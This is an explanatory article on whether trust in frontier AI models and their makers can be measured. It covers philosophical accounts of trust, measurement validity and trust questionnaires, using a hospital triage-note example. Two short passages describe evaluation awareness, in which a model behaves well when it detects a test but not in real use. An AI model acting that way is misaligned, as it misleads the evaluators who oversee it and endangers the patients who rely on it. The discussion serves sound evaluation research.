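# Can trust in frontier AI systems and the companies that build them be measured?

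## What trust, trustworthiness and trust signals are

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of people and organisations to depend on AI systems and the companies behind them when they stand to lose something if either fails. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have studied it for decades, first with autopilots and factory controllers and now with language models. Much of the current interest is in frontier AI companies, also called labs, which train models at or near the most capable level.

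A report that a model is "trusted", or that a company scores well on "trust", could be based on any of several different measurements. A pollster may have asked people whether they trust the product. An engineer may have counted the model's correct answers. A product team may have logged how often users accepted the model's suggestions, or an analyst may have checked which policies the company has published. A model or company can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

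### A trusts B to do X

Trust usually has the form "A trusts B to do X", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, which takes the formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin. A claim that a model is trusted is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who trusts it and to do what. For example, a hospital might be choosing a language model to write triage notes, the short records that emergency staff use to decide which patient a doctor sees first. A nurse interviews the patient, the model drafts a note from the recording, and the nurse signs it. The nurses may trust the model to summarise the interview but not to decide how urgent the case is. The hospital's lawyers may have no view on the summaries but doubt that the company behind the model will keep the recordings private.

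Trust is not a property of the model alone, because it also depends on who is trusting. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe a "propensity to trust", a stable trait that people have before they know anything about the other party. A credulous group would therefore give the same model a different trust score than a wary group would. Trust also depends on the task. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

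Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and accepts the risk whether or not there is any way to check on that party or control it. This vulnerability distinguishes trusting someone from being able to predict them, and trusting a system from using it. A boss who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. If a second nurse checked every draft against the recording, the ward could use the model all day with hardly any trust in it.

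The most common definition of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which calls trust "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, although some philosophers object that people can only rely on machines, not trust them.

Lee and See call trust an "attitude" to distinguish it from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or a company's word. Trust encourages reliance, but so do a heavy workload and a lack of confidence in one's own skill. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Conversely, Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted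 an AI system and then did not use it. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of trust. If a hospital makes its model compulsory, it will record full uptake even if some nurses distrust the model.

### What makes something worth trusting

Trustworthiness is what makes a system or company deserve trust for a given purpose, whether or not anyone trusts it. It is closer to a property of the system or company than trust is, but it still depends on the task and the stakes. A model that omits one detail in two hundred may be good enough for a staff newsletter but not for triage. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system should specify the "contract", meaning the behaviour the truster expects, and the conditions under which it should hold. Their example is a classifier of medical samples that does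 well on samples like those in its training data and poorly on samples with rare features. A triage model could likewise pass every test on clear recordings but fail when many patients speak through an interpreter.

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. In the hospital's case, ability is mostly a question about the model, such as whether its note mentions the allergy. Benevolence and integrity are mostly questions about the company, such as whether it would warn the hospital of a defect it discovered after the sale, and whether it uses the recordings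 only as it promised.

Mayer and colleagues define benevolence and integrity by what the truster believes, and their diagram labels all three components "factors of perceived trustworthiness". Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy someone believes a system or company to be. A questionnaire that asks people whether a company is competent, honest and well-meaning measures that belief rather than the company's actual trustworthiness, so an honest company with a bad reputation will get a low score.

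The hospital can test ability for itself on old recordings, but it cannot observe the company's intentions directly. It relies instead on trust signals, which are observable things, such as a certificate, a pledge or a published safety report, from which outsiders infer trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues stress that people draw these inferences quickly and from little evidence, and they warn that developers could use badges for "trustworthy" AI to win trust that their products do not merit. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market cannot tell responsible AI from imitations and so does not reward it. This diagnosis suits the paper's proposed remedy, an independent certificate, but the hospital's case supports it, since a sincere pledge and an empty one look the same on the company's website.

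In the simplest case, a trustworthy company gives accurate signals, which lead people to see it as trustworthy, then to trust it, and then to rely on it. Any of these steps can fail, so measuring one part of the sequence gives only indirect evidence about the rest.

### Four outcomes in one hospital

Suppose the nurses, writing by hand, leave out a critical fact such as a drug allergy in one note in 400. The hospital is considering two models and will accept a model only if it leaves out such a fact in fewer than one note in 1,000. The ward writes 200 notes a day, and a quick read of a draft catches none of the omissions.

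| | Model that omits a critical fact in 1 note in 2,000 (trustworthy for this job) | Model that omits a critical fact in 1 note in 100 (not trustworthy for this job) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses trust it | They skim the drafts and sign. One omission reaches a doctor about every ten days. | They skim the drafts and sign. Two omissions reach a doctor every day. |
| Nurses do not trust it | They write every note by hand. One omission every two days, as before, and the hospital pays for software that nobody uses. | They write every note by hand. One omission every two days, as before, and the hospital drops the model after the trial. |

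A staff survey would show which row the ward is in, and a comparison of drafts with recordings would show which column. Both are needed to find the cell. A rise in trust prevents omissions with the better model but causes them with the worse one, so it isn't good in itself. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out the same four combinations and concludes that designers should try to avoid both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, rather than maximize trust.

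Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, so the four cells are a simplification. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Nurses with poor resolution would trust both models in the table about equally.

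Nurses may trust a model that deserves it, but for the wrong reasons. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the nurses trust the model because a famous hospital uses it, or because its prose is fluent, their trust is correct only by luck. They would keep signing the drafts if the company replaced the model with a worse one that wrote equally well, whereas warranted trust would fall. A hospital could test for this safely on stored recordings by degrading the drafts without telling the nurses and checking whether their trust drops. Even a hospital that trusts a model because of a careful trial may turn out to be wrong.

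### Measuring a quality that nobody can observe

Trust and trustworthiness are both constructs, which are qualities that nobody can observe directly. Socioeconomic status and a teacher's effectiveness are other examples. Researchers infer a construct from indicators, which are observable items that they count or grade, such as income or pupils' test results. These terms come from the social sciences, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought them to computer science.

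Even height, which is about as observable as a quality can be, takes some care. If someone measures a person's height repeatedly, the nth reading is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where *h* is the true height and *ε* the error in that reading. When the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on *h*. The heights that people give on dating websites are another matter. Men and women both exaggerate, men by more, and averaging a million profiles leaves the exaggeration in place. The same goes for anyone who uses a trust survey to gauge trustworthiness. Ten thousand more respondents will give a more precise figure for what people believe, and will bring nobody closer to knowing how often the model loses an allergy.

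A measure is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result when the underlying quality has not changed. Reliability in this sense is a property of the measure, not of the AI model being measured. Jacobs and Wallach describe how a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year, so the swing suggests an unreliable measure. A similar jump in an AI model's score may be correct if the company updated the model between tests.

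Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it and stress that it can't be settled with a yes or no. One aspect, content validity, is whether the measure covers all the relevant parts of that quality and nothing else. Income alone is a poor measure of socioeconomic status because it omits wealth, education and occupation. An index that grades AI companies by counting their published policies covers disclosure but not whether anyone follows the policies.

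Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. This agreement is good evidence for a measure only if researchers have already validated the others. Two scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend would probably agree if both treated arrests as a record of crimes, but they would share the same mistake. Two rankings of AI companies could likewise agree just because both draw on the companies' own reports. An auditor helps to the extent that they check the company's claims independently, and an assurance level indicates how much they checked and how much they took on the company's word.

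A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should be related to the construct. A well-known failure comes from US health care programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes have used software to choose whom to enrol, and much of that software uses patients' expected costs as a proxy for their needs. But people with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are, so even an accurate cost forecast can understate their needs. Jacobs and Wallach report an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. In one model they examined, only 18% of the patients selected for enrolment were Black.

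For the triage model, the equivalent check is whether models with higher scores lose fewer critical facts on the ward. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can make the prediction less accurate. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score may be repeatable but still be a poor guide to its work with patients.

Researchers often fail to distinguish trust from trustworthiness when they measure them. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues went through the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics, from 2018 onwards for *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review that appeared in October 2025. They found 241 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that did something concrete to define, measure or model it. The version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026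 describes a "problematic conflation" of measuring trust, a psychological state, with measuring trustworthiness, the properties of a system that would warrant that trust. The papers used "trustworthiness" for both, and their measures of it included agree-or-disagree questionnaires, counts of how often participants went along with the AI's answer, and statistics on the system's accuracy.

Most of the papers (34 of 43) also did not explicitly report any attempt to verify or validate their approach. Transparency was mentioned in 21 papers, but safety in only three. These counts depend on judgement. Three researchers independently coded a sample of the papers and at first agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This rose to 0.91 after they discussed their differences. The papers also come from only two conferences, which are a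 small part of AI research. But the people at these conferences study the ethics of AI professionally, and company marketing departments are unlikely to use the word more strictly than they do.

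## Whether AI systems and companies can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers think people can only rely on machines such as cars, not trust them, and some think the same of banks, although people say they trust cars and banks as well as friends. Anyone measuring trust in AI has to take a position on this because it determines what counts as evidence. If a hospital can only rely on its triage model, the model's error rate covers most of what the hospital needs to know. The error rate doesn't cover motives or promises, which the hospital would also need to consider if trust depends on them.

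### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier draws an influential distinction between trusting someone, which means relying on their goodwill towards you, and merely relying on them, which may mean counting on habit or fear, even if they bear you ill will. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he never kept his routine for their benefit. A friend who passes on a secret, however, does betray the person who confided it.

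Suppose the triage model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note that a nurse then signs. By Baier's test, the model is faulty but has not betrayed her. If she then learns that the company knew about the defect and kept quiet to protect its sales, she can rightly say that the company betrayed her.

Feelings are an unsafe guide to the difference between trust and reliance, because one user may feel betrayed by a chatbot while another isn't bothered by a company's broken promise. Philosophers ask whether the feeling would be appropriate. Everyday speech doesn't settle the difference either. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, point out that it makes perfect sense to say that one trusts a scale or relies on a cardiologist. People who answer a survey question about trust will therefore mean different things by the word.

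### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something else. They disagree about what the something else is.

Baier holds that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other party's goodwill. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trusted party must also be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the objections that people trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well, and that a con artist relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones later gave up the goodwill account because she came to think that "goodwill" is too narrow if it means friendly feeling, and that a broader definition covers almost any positive motive.

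A triage model fails this test unless something inside it amounts to caring about the patients, and sympathetic phrases in its notes would not show that. A company comes closer to passing, because Jones allowed that firms and government bodies have wills in a broad sense of the word. She also left open the possibility that machines could one day be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as writing that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

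Russell Hardin's account of trust suits companies well because it rests on self-interest rather than goodwill. On this account, a hospital trusts its AI supplier when it expects the supplier to look after the hospital's interests because the supplier wants to keep the relationship going. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. The model has no stake in whether the hospital renews the contract, so any encapsulated interest belongs to the company.

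The weakness of the account is that relationships end. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, explains this with the Trust Game, an experiment in which an investor can give a recipient some or all of, say, £100. The amount given is quadrupled, and the recipient decides how much to return. If the two will play again, the recipient has a reason to share. That reason disappears if there is only one round, or if both players know which round is the last. A recipient who will keep everything in the last round gives the investor no reason to invest in it. The recipient then has nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A company that is about to drop a product is close to its last round with the customers who use it. People do mostly cooperate in single-round games with strangers, which suggests that the prospect of future dealings is not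 their only motive.

Self-interest also gives a party reason to treat others well only where they would notice bad treatment. The Stanford encyclopedia describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that they stay and he can daydream about them. He serves enough of their interests to keep them there but ignores one they don't know he is violating. An AI company could likewise serve the hospital well where it would notice a lapse and misuse the recordings where it wouldn't.

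Katherine Hawley defined trust without reference to motives. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. In her example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and a co-worker eats the leftovers. The co-worker can rely on the leftovers but has no cause to feel betrayed when there are none. If the two have come to plan their lunches together, a missing lunch calls for an apology. Her account may exclude some real cases of trust. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor struggling in the water who trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first and felt betrayed when they followed it.

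Hawley's account fits companies easily, because they often make commitments in contracts, privacy policies and public pledges. It fits a model less well. A model can produce the sentence "I will keep this confidential", but it cannot sign a contract or pay damages. Hawley also counts commitments that come with a role, and one could argue that a triage model acquires some by doing part of a nurse's job. But it seems more natural to assign those commitments to the company that sells the model for that job.

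### The category-error objection

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, develops the objection in detail. He argues that when one person trusts another to do something, the truster is confident that the other will do it, thinks the other competent, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. These conditions can all be met when the other is an AI system. But the truster is also open to betrayal and expects the other to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan holds that AI systems cannot act from goodwill, because nothing matters to them, and cannot have obligations, because they are not responsible for what they do, so people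 can only rely on them. He discusses an imagined robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on an emergency trip to hospital. Its owner may be disappointed, but the robot did not betray him, because its programming meant it could not have done otherwise. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about AI in medicine.

On this argument, calling a model untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues compare it to giving a number a colour. Ryan also worries that, in practice, people who blame a machine for breaking their trust may not hold its makers responsible. He would speak of "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the people in them.

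Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and in 2020 he could call anything more general speculative. Frontier models now handle too wide a range of unfamiliar tasks to count as narrow AI. His reasons still apply to them, though, because having more skills doesn't show that a system can feel or be held responsible. His point about responsibility is firmer, since a hospital can sue a company but not a model. His point about feeling is harder to establish because there is no agreed test for whether an AI system feels anything.

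### Three replies

Kelp and Simion (2024) argue in *Trustworthy AI* that things without motives can have obligations, because anything with a function ought to work in a certain way. A heart ought to pump blood, for example, and a diagnostic system ought to find tumours. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what its function requires under normal conditions. They add that people ordinarily say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's wreck, and that anyone who reserves trust for people has to explain why this ordinary way of speaking is mistaken.

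This sets a very low bar for having an obligation. A stopped clock fails to do what it ought to do, but it wrongs nobody. Critics of the account raise a more troubling case, in which YouTube's recommender system fulfils its function of keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that the system would then be trustworthy for keeping people watching but not for preventing conspiracy theories. The reply is consistent, but it means a trustworthiness score is uninformative until someone states the function and whose purposes it serves.

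Zanotti and colleagues concede that models have no motives, but defend the term "trustworthy AI" because it is useful. They define it as reliable AI that also has ethically relevant features, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. Software that detects skin cancer can match doctors in testing but do significantly worse on dark skin, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference. Zanotti and colleagues treat trust in AI and trust in people as two concepts with a shared core, because in both someone is vulnerable and reliability alone is not enough.

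Ryan could accept all of these requirements and call the result "reliable and fair AI". Even the failure on dark skin is a failure of reliability if we measure reliability separately for each group of patients. The proposal gives good reasons to measure more than average accuracy, but weaker reasons to think that the extra measurements capture anything like a person's trustworthiness.

Jacovi and colleagues offer a definition that an evaluator can use more directly. They build on Hawley and treat all trust in AI as contractual, meaning that the user believes the system will keep a particular contract. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract, which can be something other than overall accuracy. They imagine a classifier that does no better than guessing on a two-way task, but whose errors follow a pattern. If it scores loan applicants and does well on some groups,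 a user who knows which groups those are can trust its scores for them. They hold that AI has no intent of its own, and that the contracts a model can maintain reflect its developer's intent. Trust in the developer is then trust between people, which they leave out of their definition.

Users may still assume a contract that nobody agreed to keep. Even when the contract is explicit, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* notes, a user's belief that the system will keep it may have nothing to do with the system's actual trustworthiness. The word "capable" raises a harder problem, because nurses need a model that *will* mention the allergy, and a model that can mention it may still fail to. Jacovi and colleagues could ignore this difference because they assumed that an AI system has well-defined capabilities and no intentions. Evaluation awareness makes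 the difference matter, since a model that behaves well when it detects a test has shown that it can keep the contract but may still not keep it on the ward.

### Models that follow a written specification

Some AI companies now write specifications of how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. These specifications partly provide the explicit contract that Jacovi and colleagues ask for. If a specification forbids the model from presenting a guess as something the patient said, the hospital can check the model's drafts for violations.

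It changes less on the other accounts. In Ryan's view, training a model to act as if it cared about patients would produce only a programmed response. On Hawley's account, a published specification could count as a commitment, but it would be the company's commitment, and only if the company wrote it as something it will do rather than something it hopes to do.

A specification also can't list every way an AI system might overstep. Baier observes that people who entrust something to others usually leave them some discretion and expect them to sense its limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions. A triage model that raised a patient's urgency rating when the nurse had asked only for a summary would overstep in the same way. Specifications therefore have to include instructions like "use good judgement", and evaluators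 then need judgement too when they measure conformity.

The training may also instil something other than what the document describes. Discussing Kelp and Simion, *Beyond the algorithm* distinguishes between functions that come from a designer's intentions and functions that emerge through a history of successful performance. A specification records the designer's intentions. If the people who rated drafts during training preferred smooth prose and rarely checked the recordings, training has fitted the model to write smooth prose, whatever the document says about allergies.

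### Companies make promises, and then they change

The category-error objection is much weaker against companies. Ryan accepts that people can trust them and gives the example of the auction site eBay, whose users rely on the website to work and trust the company to deal with fraud. Philosophers disagree over whether such trust is in the organisation itself or in all the individuals who make it up.

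The disagreement matters in practice when those individuals leave. Suppose the hospital chose its supplier because the founders had always reported defects promptly, but they sell the company in the second year of a five-year contract. If the hospital trusted the founders, it has lost its reason for trust. If it trusted the company, the contract still binds the new owners, but they can drop any voluntary pledge. Either way, the record under the old owners is now weaker evidence of how the company will behave. A measure of a company's trustworthiness therefore needs a date, and evaluators should repeat it after a change of owners, leaders or policy.

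Companies also have mixed motives. Baier describes a shopkeeper whose customers rely on his concern for profit to make him guard against poisoned food. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't cut into his profits. When an AI company does something both decent and profitable, outsiders cannot tell which motive led to it. They learn more from whether the company warns customers about a problem when the warning would reduce sales.

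An article in The Hedgehog Review (2001) argues that such dealings are better described as confidence than trust. Baier had written that she trusts her plumber, but the article points out that she can refuse to hire him again, warn her neighbours and complain. Much of the hospital's relationship with its supplier is also confidence in this sense, because the hospital has a contract and lawyers. But sanctions deter only breaches that somebody might discover. If the company could reuse the recordings undetected, the hospital depends on the company's honesty.

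### Whether checking replaces trust

On some accounts, checking on a trusted party destroys the trust to be measured. Faulkner holds that to trust is to forgo precautions, as when someone leaves a closed diary where their partner will see it or accepts a mechanic's quote without getting a second one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who trusts a driver to go straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, by which point the trust seems to be gone. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they are healthy.

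In Ferrario and co-authors' definition of trust in medical AI, as Zanotti and colleagues describe it, a physician starts by relying on a system and updating her beliefs about its performance. She comes to trust it when she still relies on it but stops updating those beliefs. By that definition, a hospital that keeps monitoring its model does not trust it, however well the model performs.

Verification can only partly substitute for trust. According to a lecture hosted by the University of Cambridge, people who have guarantees or proofs don't need to trust, but guarantees are always incomplete, and the arrangements that enforce them also depend on trust. For example, a hospital that accepts an auditor's report instead of the company's word still has to trust the auditor.

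Partial checks also leave most of the risk in place. Suppose the ward compares 10 of its 200 daily notes with the recordings and depends on the model for the other 190. After 30 days it has checked 300 notes. If the model omits a critical fact in one note in 100, the chance of finding no omissions in those 300 is only about 5%. If it does so in one note in 2,000, the chance is about 86%. The checks therefore give the ward good evidence about how reliable its model is, but the ward is vulnerable the whole time it is gathering that evidence. Planning for failure also seems compatible with trust. A parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trusts the teenager.

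Checking on people can insult them, which is one reason to limit checks. But according to *Baier's Hume*, a book chapter on Baier's work, she counted both constant checking and refusing to check for fear of giving offence among the pathologies of trust. The risk of insult gives the hospital no reason to limit its checks on a model. A company may take offence, but if it asks to be excused from checks because it wants to be trusted, it is making the same request a dishonest company would make.

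The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", as she puts it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, rather than a particular amount of trust. People trusted too much when they gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and too little when they refused the MMR vaccine for their children and risked measles. Another of her talks, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to whole professions, but someone deciding whether to trust needs to judge a particular claim or commitment from evidence of honesty, competence and reliability.

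She thinks checking is useful if it makes people behave better or gives outsiders evidence they can use, but she warns that it often does neither. Polls generally showed trust falling over the same decades in which institutions faced growing demands for accountability, and she finds it astonishing that so few researchers have investigated why.

O'Neill's answer does not settle whether a closely monitored relationship still counts as trust. An evaluator can leave that question open, because verification measures trustworthiness rather than trust.

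### What each position leaves to measure

If Ryan is right, evaluators should report a model's reliability and not call it "trust". The hospital would count omitted facts per thousand notes, with separate counts for groups such as patients who speak through an interpreter. Zanotti and colleagues would add measures of fairness and transparency, such as whether a nurse can trace each statement in the note to a moment in the recording.

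On the contractual account, the quantity to measure is conformity to a specification. *Trust in AI* (2022) proposes a "contractual trustworthiness score", an evaluator's subjective likelihood that a model will succeed on a given contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. The hospital would want separate scores for omissions and confidentiality, because a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other. A model can also conform to its specification without being useful. If the specification left out allergies, for example, a model could follow it exactly and still harm patients.

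Under Hawley's account, an evaluator would measure how well a company keeps its commitments. The evaluator would list what the company undertook to do, wait for each commitment to fall due and count how many it met. The evaluator would also need to report how much the company undertook, because a company that made no commitments would have broken none. Under Hardin's account, the evaluator would instead estimate the company's incentives: what it would lose if the hospital left, and how likely the hospital is to notice a reason to leave.

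Baier's account and Jones's early one require evidence of motive, which is the hardest kind to get. A model may have no motives. Evidence of a company's motives comes mainly from cases where goodwill and profit conflicted and outsiders could see which the company chose. Such cases are rare, and O'Neill points out that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are, so any score for motive will rest on only a few cases.

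## Measuring how much people trust AI systems and their makers

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. Questionnaires contain a series of questions for the users of one system, while opinion polls contain one or two for the public. Other researchers observe what people do with a system's advice. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

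### How researchers build a questionnaire

If a hospital asks its nurses "Do you trust the triage model?", one nurse may be thinking of the model's accuracy and another of what the company does with the recordings. Researchers therefore write several statements, called items, that cover different aspects of trust, and average the answers. Together, the items form a scale.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a scale of trust in chatbots and other systems that generate text or images. Sun, Liu and colleagues took 63 items from existing scales for trust in machines and in people, and added nine after interviews and focus groups with users. They gave these items to 1,546 people in China and the United States, then removed the ones that overlapped or did not clearly belong with any others, leaving 22.

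Factor analysis helps to decide which items belong together. It treats a person's answer to item *i* as

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

where *F* is an unobserved quality called a factor, *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on that factor, and *e* is everything else that affects the answer. If one factor explains nearly all the correlation between the items, a single score can summarise them. If it doesn't, the researchers try two or more factors. They then test the result on new people, because a pattern in one sample may be a coincidence. Two common measures of fit are the RMSEA, which should be below about 0.06, and the CFI, which should be at least 0.95.

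Sun and colleagues settled on a four-factor model, which fitted the data well in a second sample of 1,426 people (RMSEA 0.055, CFI 0.956). The factors are affective trust ("AI is my close friend"), competence trust ("The AI is reliable"), benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk ("The AI is deceptive"). A nurse could score near the minimum on affective trust and still trust the triage model as much as her job requires, so the hospital would learn more from the four separate scores than from their average.

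Comparing groups also requires checking that people with equal trust answer the items in the same way. If Americans tend to give a lower answer to one item than Chinese users who trust a chatbot equally, that item could create a gap between the two countries' averages. Sun and colleagues found that the items related to the four factors in the same way in both countries, but that Chinese and American users with equal trust tended to answer some items differently. Ranking countries by raw score on this scale would therefore be unreliable.

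### The Trust in Automation Scale

Jian and colleagues wrote the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000 for automated machinery. It has seven positive items, such as "I am confident in the system", and five negative ones, such as "The system is deceptive". People rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers used it for more than twenty years with little validation, until *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AI.

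In their first study, 270 Americans each read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. Some read that the system performed well and others that it performed badly. The second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity instead. In all six comparisons, trust scores were higher for the better system by about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large difference.

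The scores were also related to people's general tendency to trust machines, although in the first study this held consistently only for systems that performed well. The scores mostly weren't related to people's tendency to trust other humans, so a hospital can't assume that nurses who readily trust colleagues will also readily trust software.

The trust scores and a few other variables together explained over 70% of the variation in whether people said they would use the system. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants answered the questions about intentions straight after those about trust, and "I would follow the system's recommendation" is close in meaning to "I can trust the system". McGrath and colleagues accept that intentions are a limited substitute for behaviour, which they did not measure.

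Twelve questions are too many for a nurse to answer after every shift, so McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version from the items that performed best. It asks people how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, of 182 and 180 people, it distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale did. None of the three items mentions integrity, but scores still fell when the description showed a lack of it. The short scale can therefore detect a fall in trust without identifying the cause. If the nurses' average drops from 6 to 4, the hospital will know something has gone wrong, but not whether the nurses have noticed missing allergies or read that the company misused recordings.

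It is also unclear whether the twelve original items measure one thing. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 Americans videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. In the untrustworthy versions, the chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single factor fitted the answers badly (RMSEA 0.157). Separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better after the researchers dropped two items, but still poorly (RMSEA 0.110). They conclude that trust and distrust are different attitudes that one person can hold at once.

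McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they note that the split may be an artefact of the wording, because nearly all the positive items fall under one factor and the negative items under the other. Either way, reporting the two scores separately has no downside. A single combined score could give a nurse who is confident in the drafts but suspicious of the system's purpose the same middling result as a nurse with no strong opinion.

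### What a high alpha shows

Studies of trust scales nearly always report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to different items go together. In its standardised form it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where *k* is the number of items and *r̄* is the average correlation between them.

In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues report an alpha of 0.90 for their PT-LLM-8, an eight-item scale for large language models (LLMs). Each item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", referring to the LLM the person uses most, and people answer from 0 to 10. The items cover accuracy, data security, fairness, harmful content, performance across topics, clear explanations, use of feedback and compliance with the law. Among 752 users in the United Kingdom, the average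 correlation between items was 0.55. With eight items, that correlation gives a standardised alpha of about 0.91, and the more common unstandardised alpha is the reported 0.90.

An alpha this high shows that random errors in individual answers largely cancel out, so the total score is fairly precise. It does not show that the items measure a single quality, because alpha also rises with the number of items. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.3 would also reach 0.90. A high alpha also does not show that every item adds information. The three-item trust scale has an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so its items are close to being the same question repeated three times.

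The evidence that PT-LLM-8 measures a single quality comes from factor analysis and is mixed. The first factor was far stronger than any other, but the RMSEA in the confirmatory sample was 0.09, even though the model allowed for some extra correlation between items. Yankouskaya and colleagues attribute the high RMSEA to the model's small size. They simulated 2,000 sets of answers for which their model was exactly right and got RMSEAs mostly between 0.05 and 0.08. The observed 0.09 is above that range, so the simulation supports their explanation less than they suggest.

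Even a perfect fit would not show what the one quality is. Users' ratings of their LLM's accuracy and of its data security correlated at 0.66, although users can sometimes check the model's answers for accuracy, while data security depends on the company's servers and staff, which they cannot see. Users gave an average of 7.2 out of 10 to the statement that the LLM would use their feedback to correct errors, although few ever learn what happens to their feedback. A general good opinion of the product would explain this pattern well. Users did make some distinctions, giving data security the lowest average (5.9) and performance across topics the highest (7.9).

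A scale can also be consistent and measure the wrong thing. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item trust scale developed with a survey of 934 people in December 2025. Three factors fitted the answers much better than one (RMSEA 0.071 against 0.179). The most consistent of the three subscales, with an alpha of 0.87, is "transparency-grounded trust", which includes items such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". Someone who distrusts AI because it doesn't explain its outputs would agree strongly and so get a higher trust score. With the three subscales in the same statistical model, people who scored high on this one used AI less often and for fewer purposes, as one would expect if it measures a demand for evidence. The subscale still makes up a third of the overall trust score.

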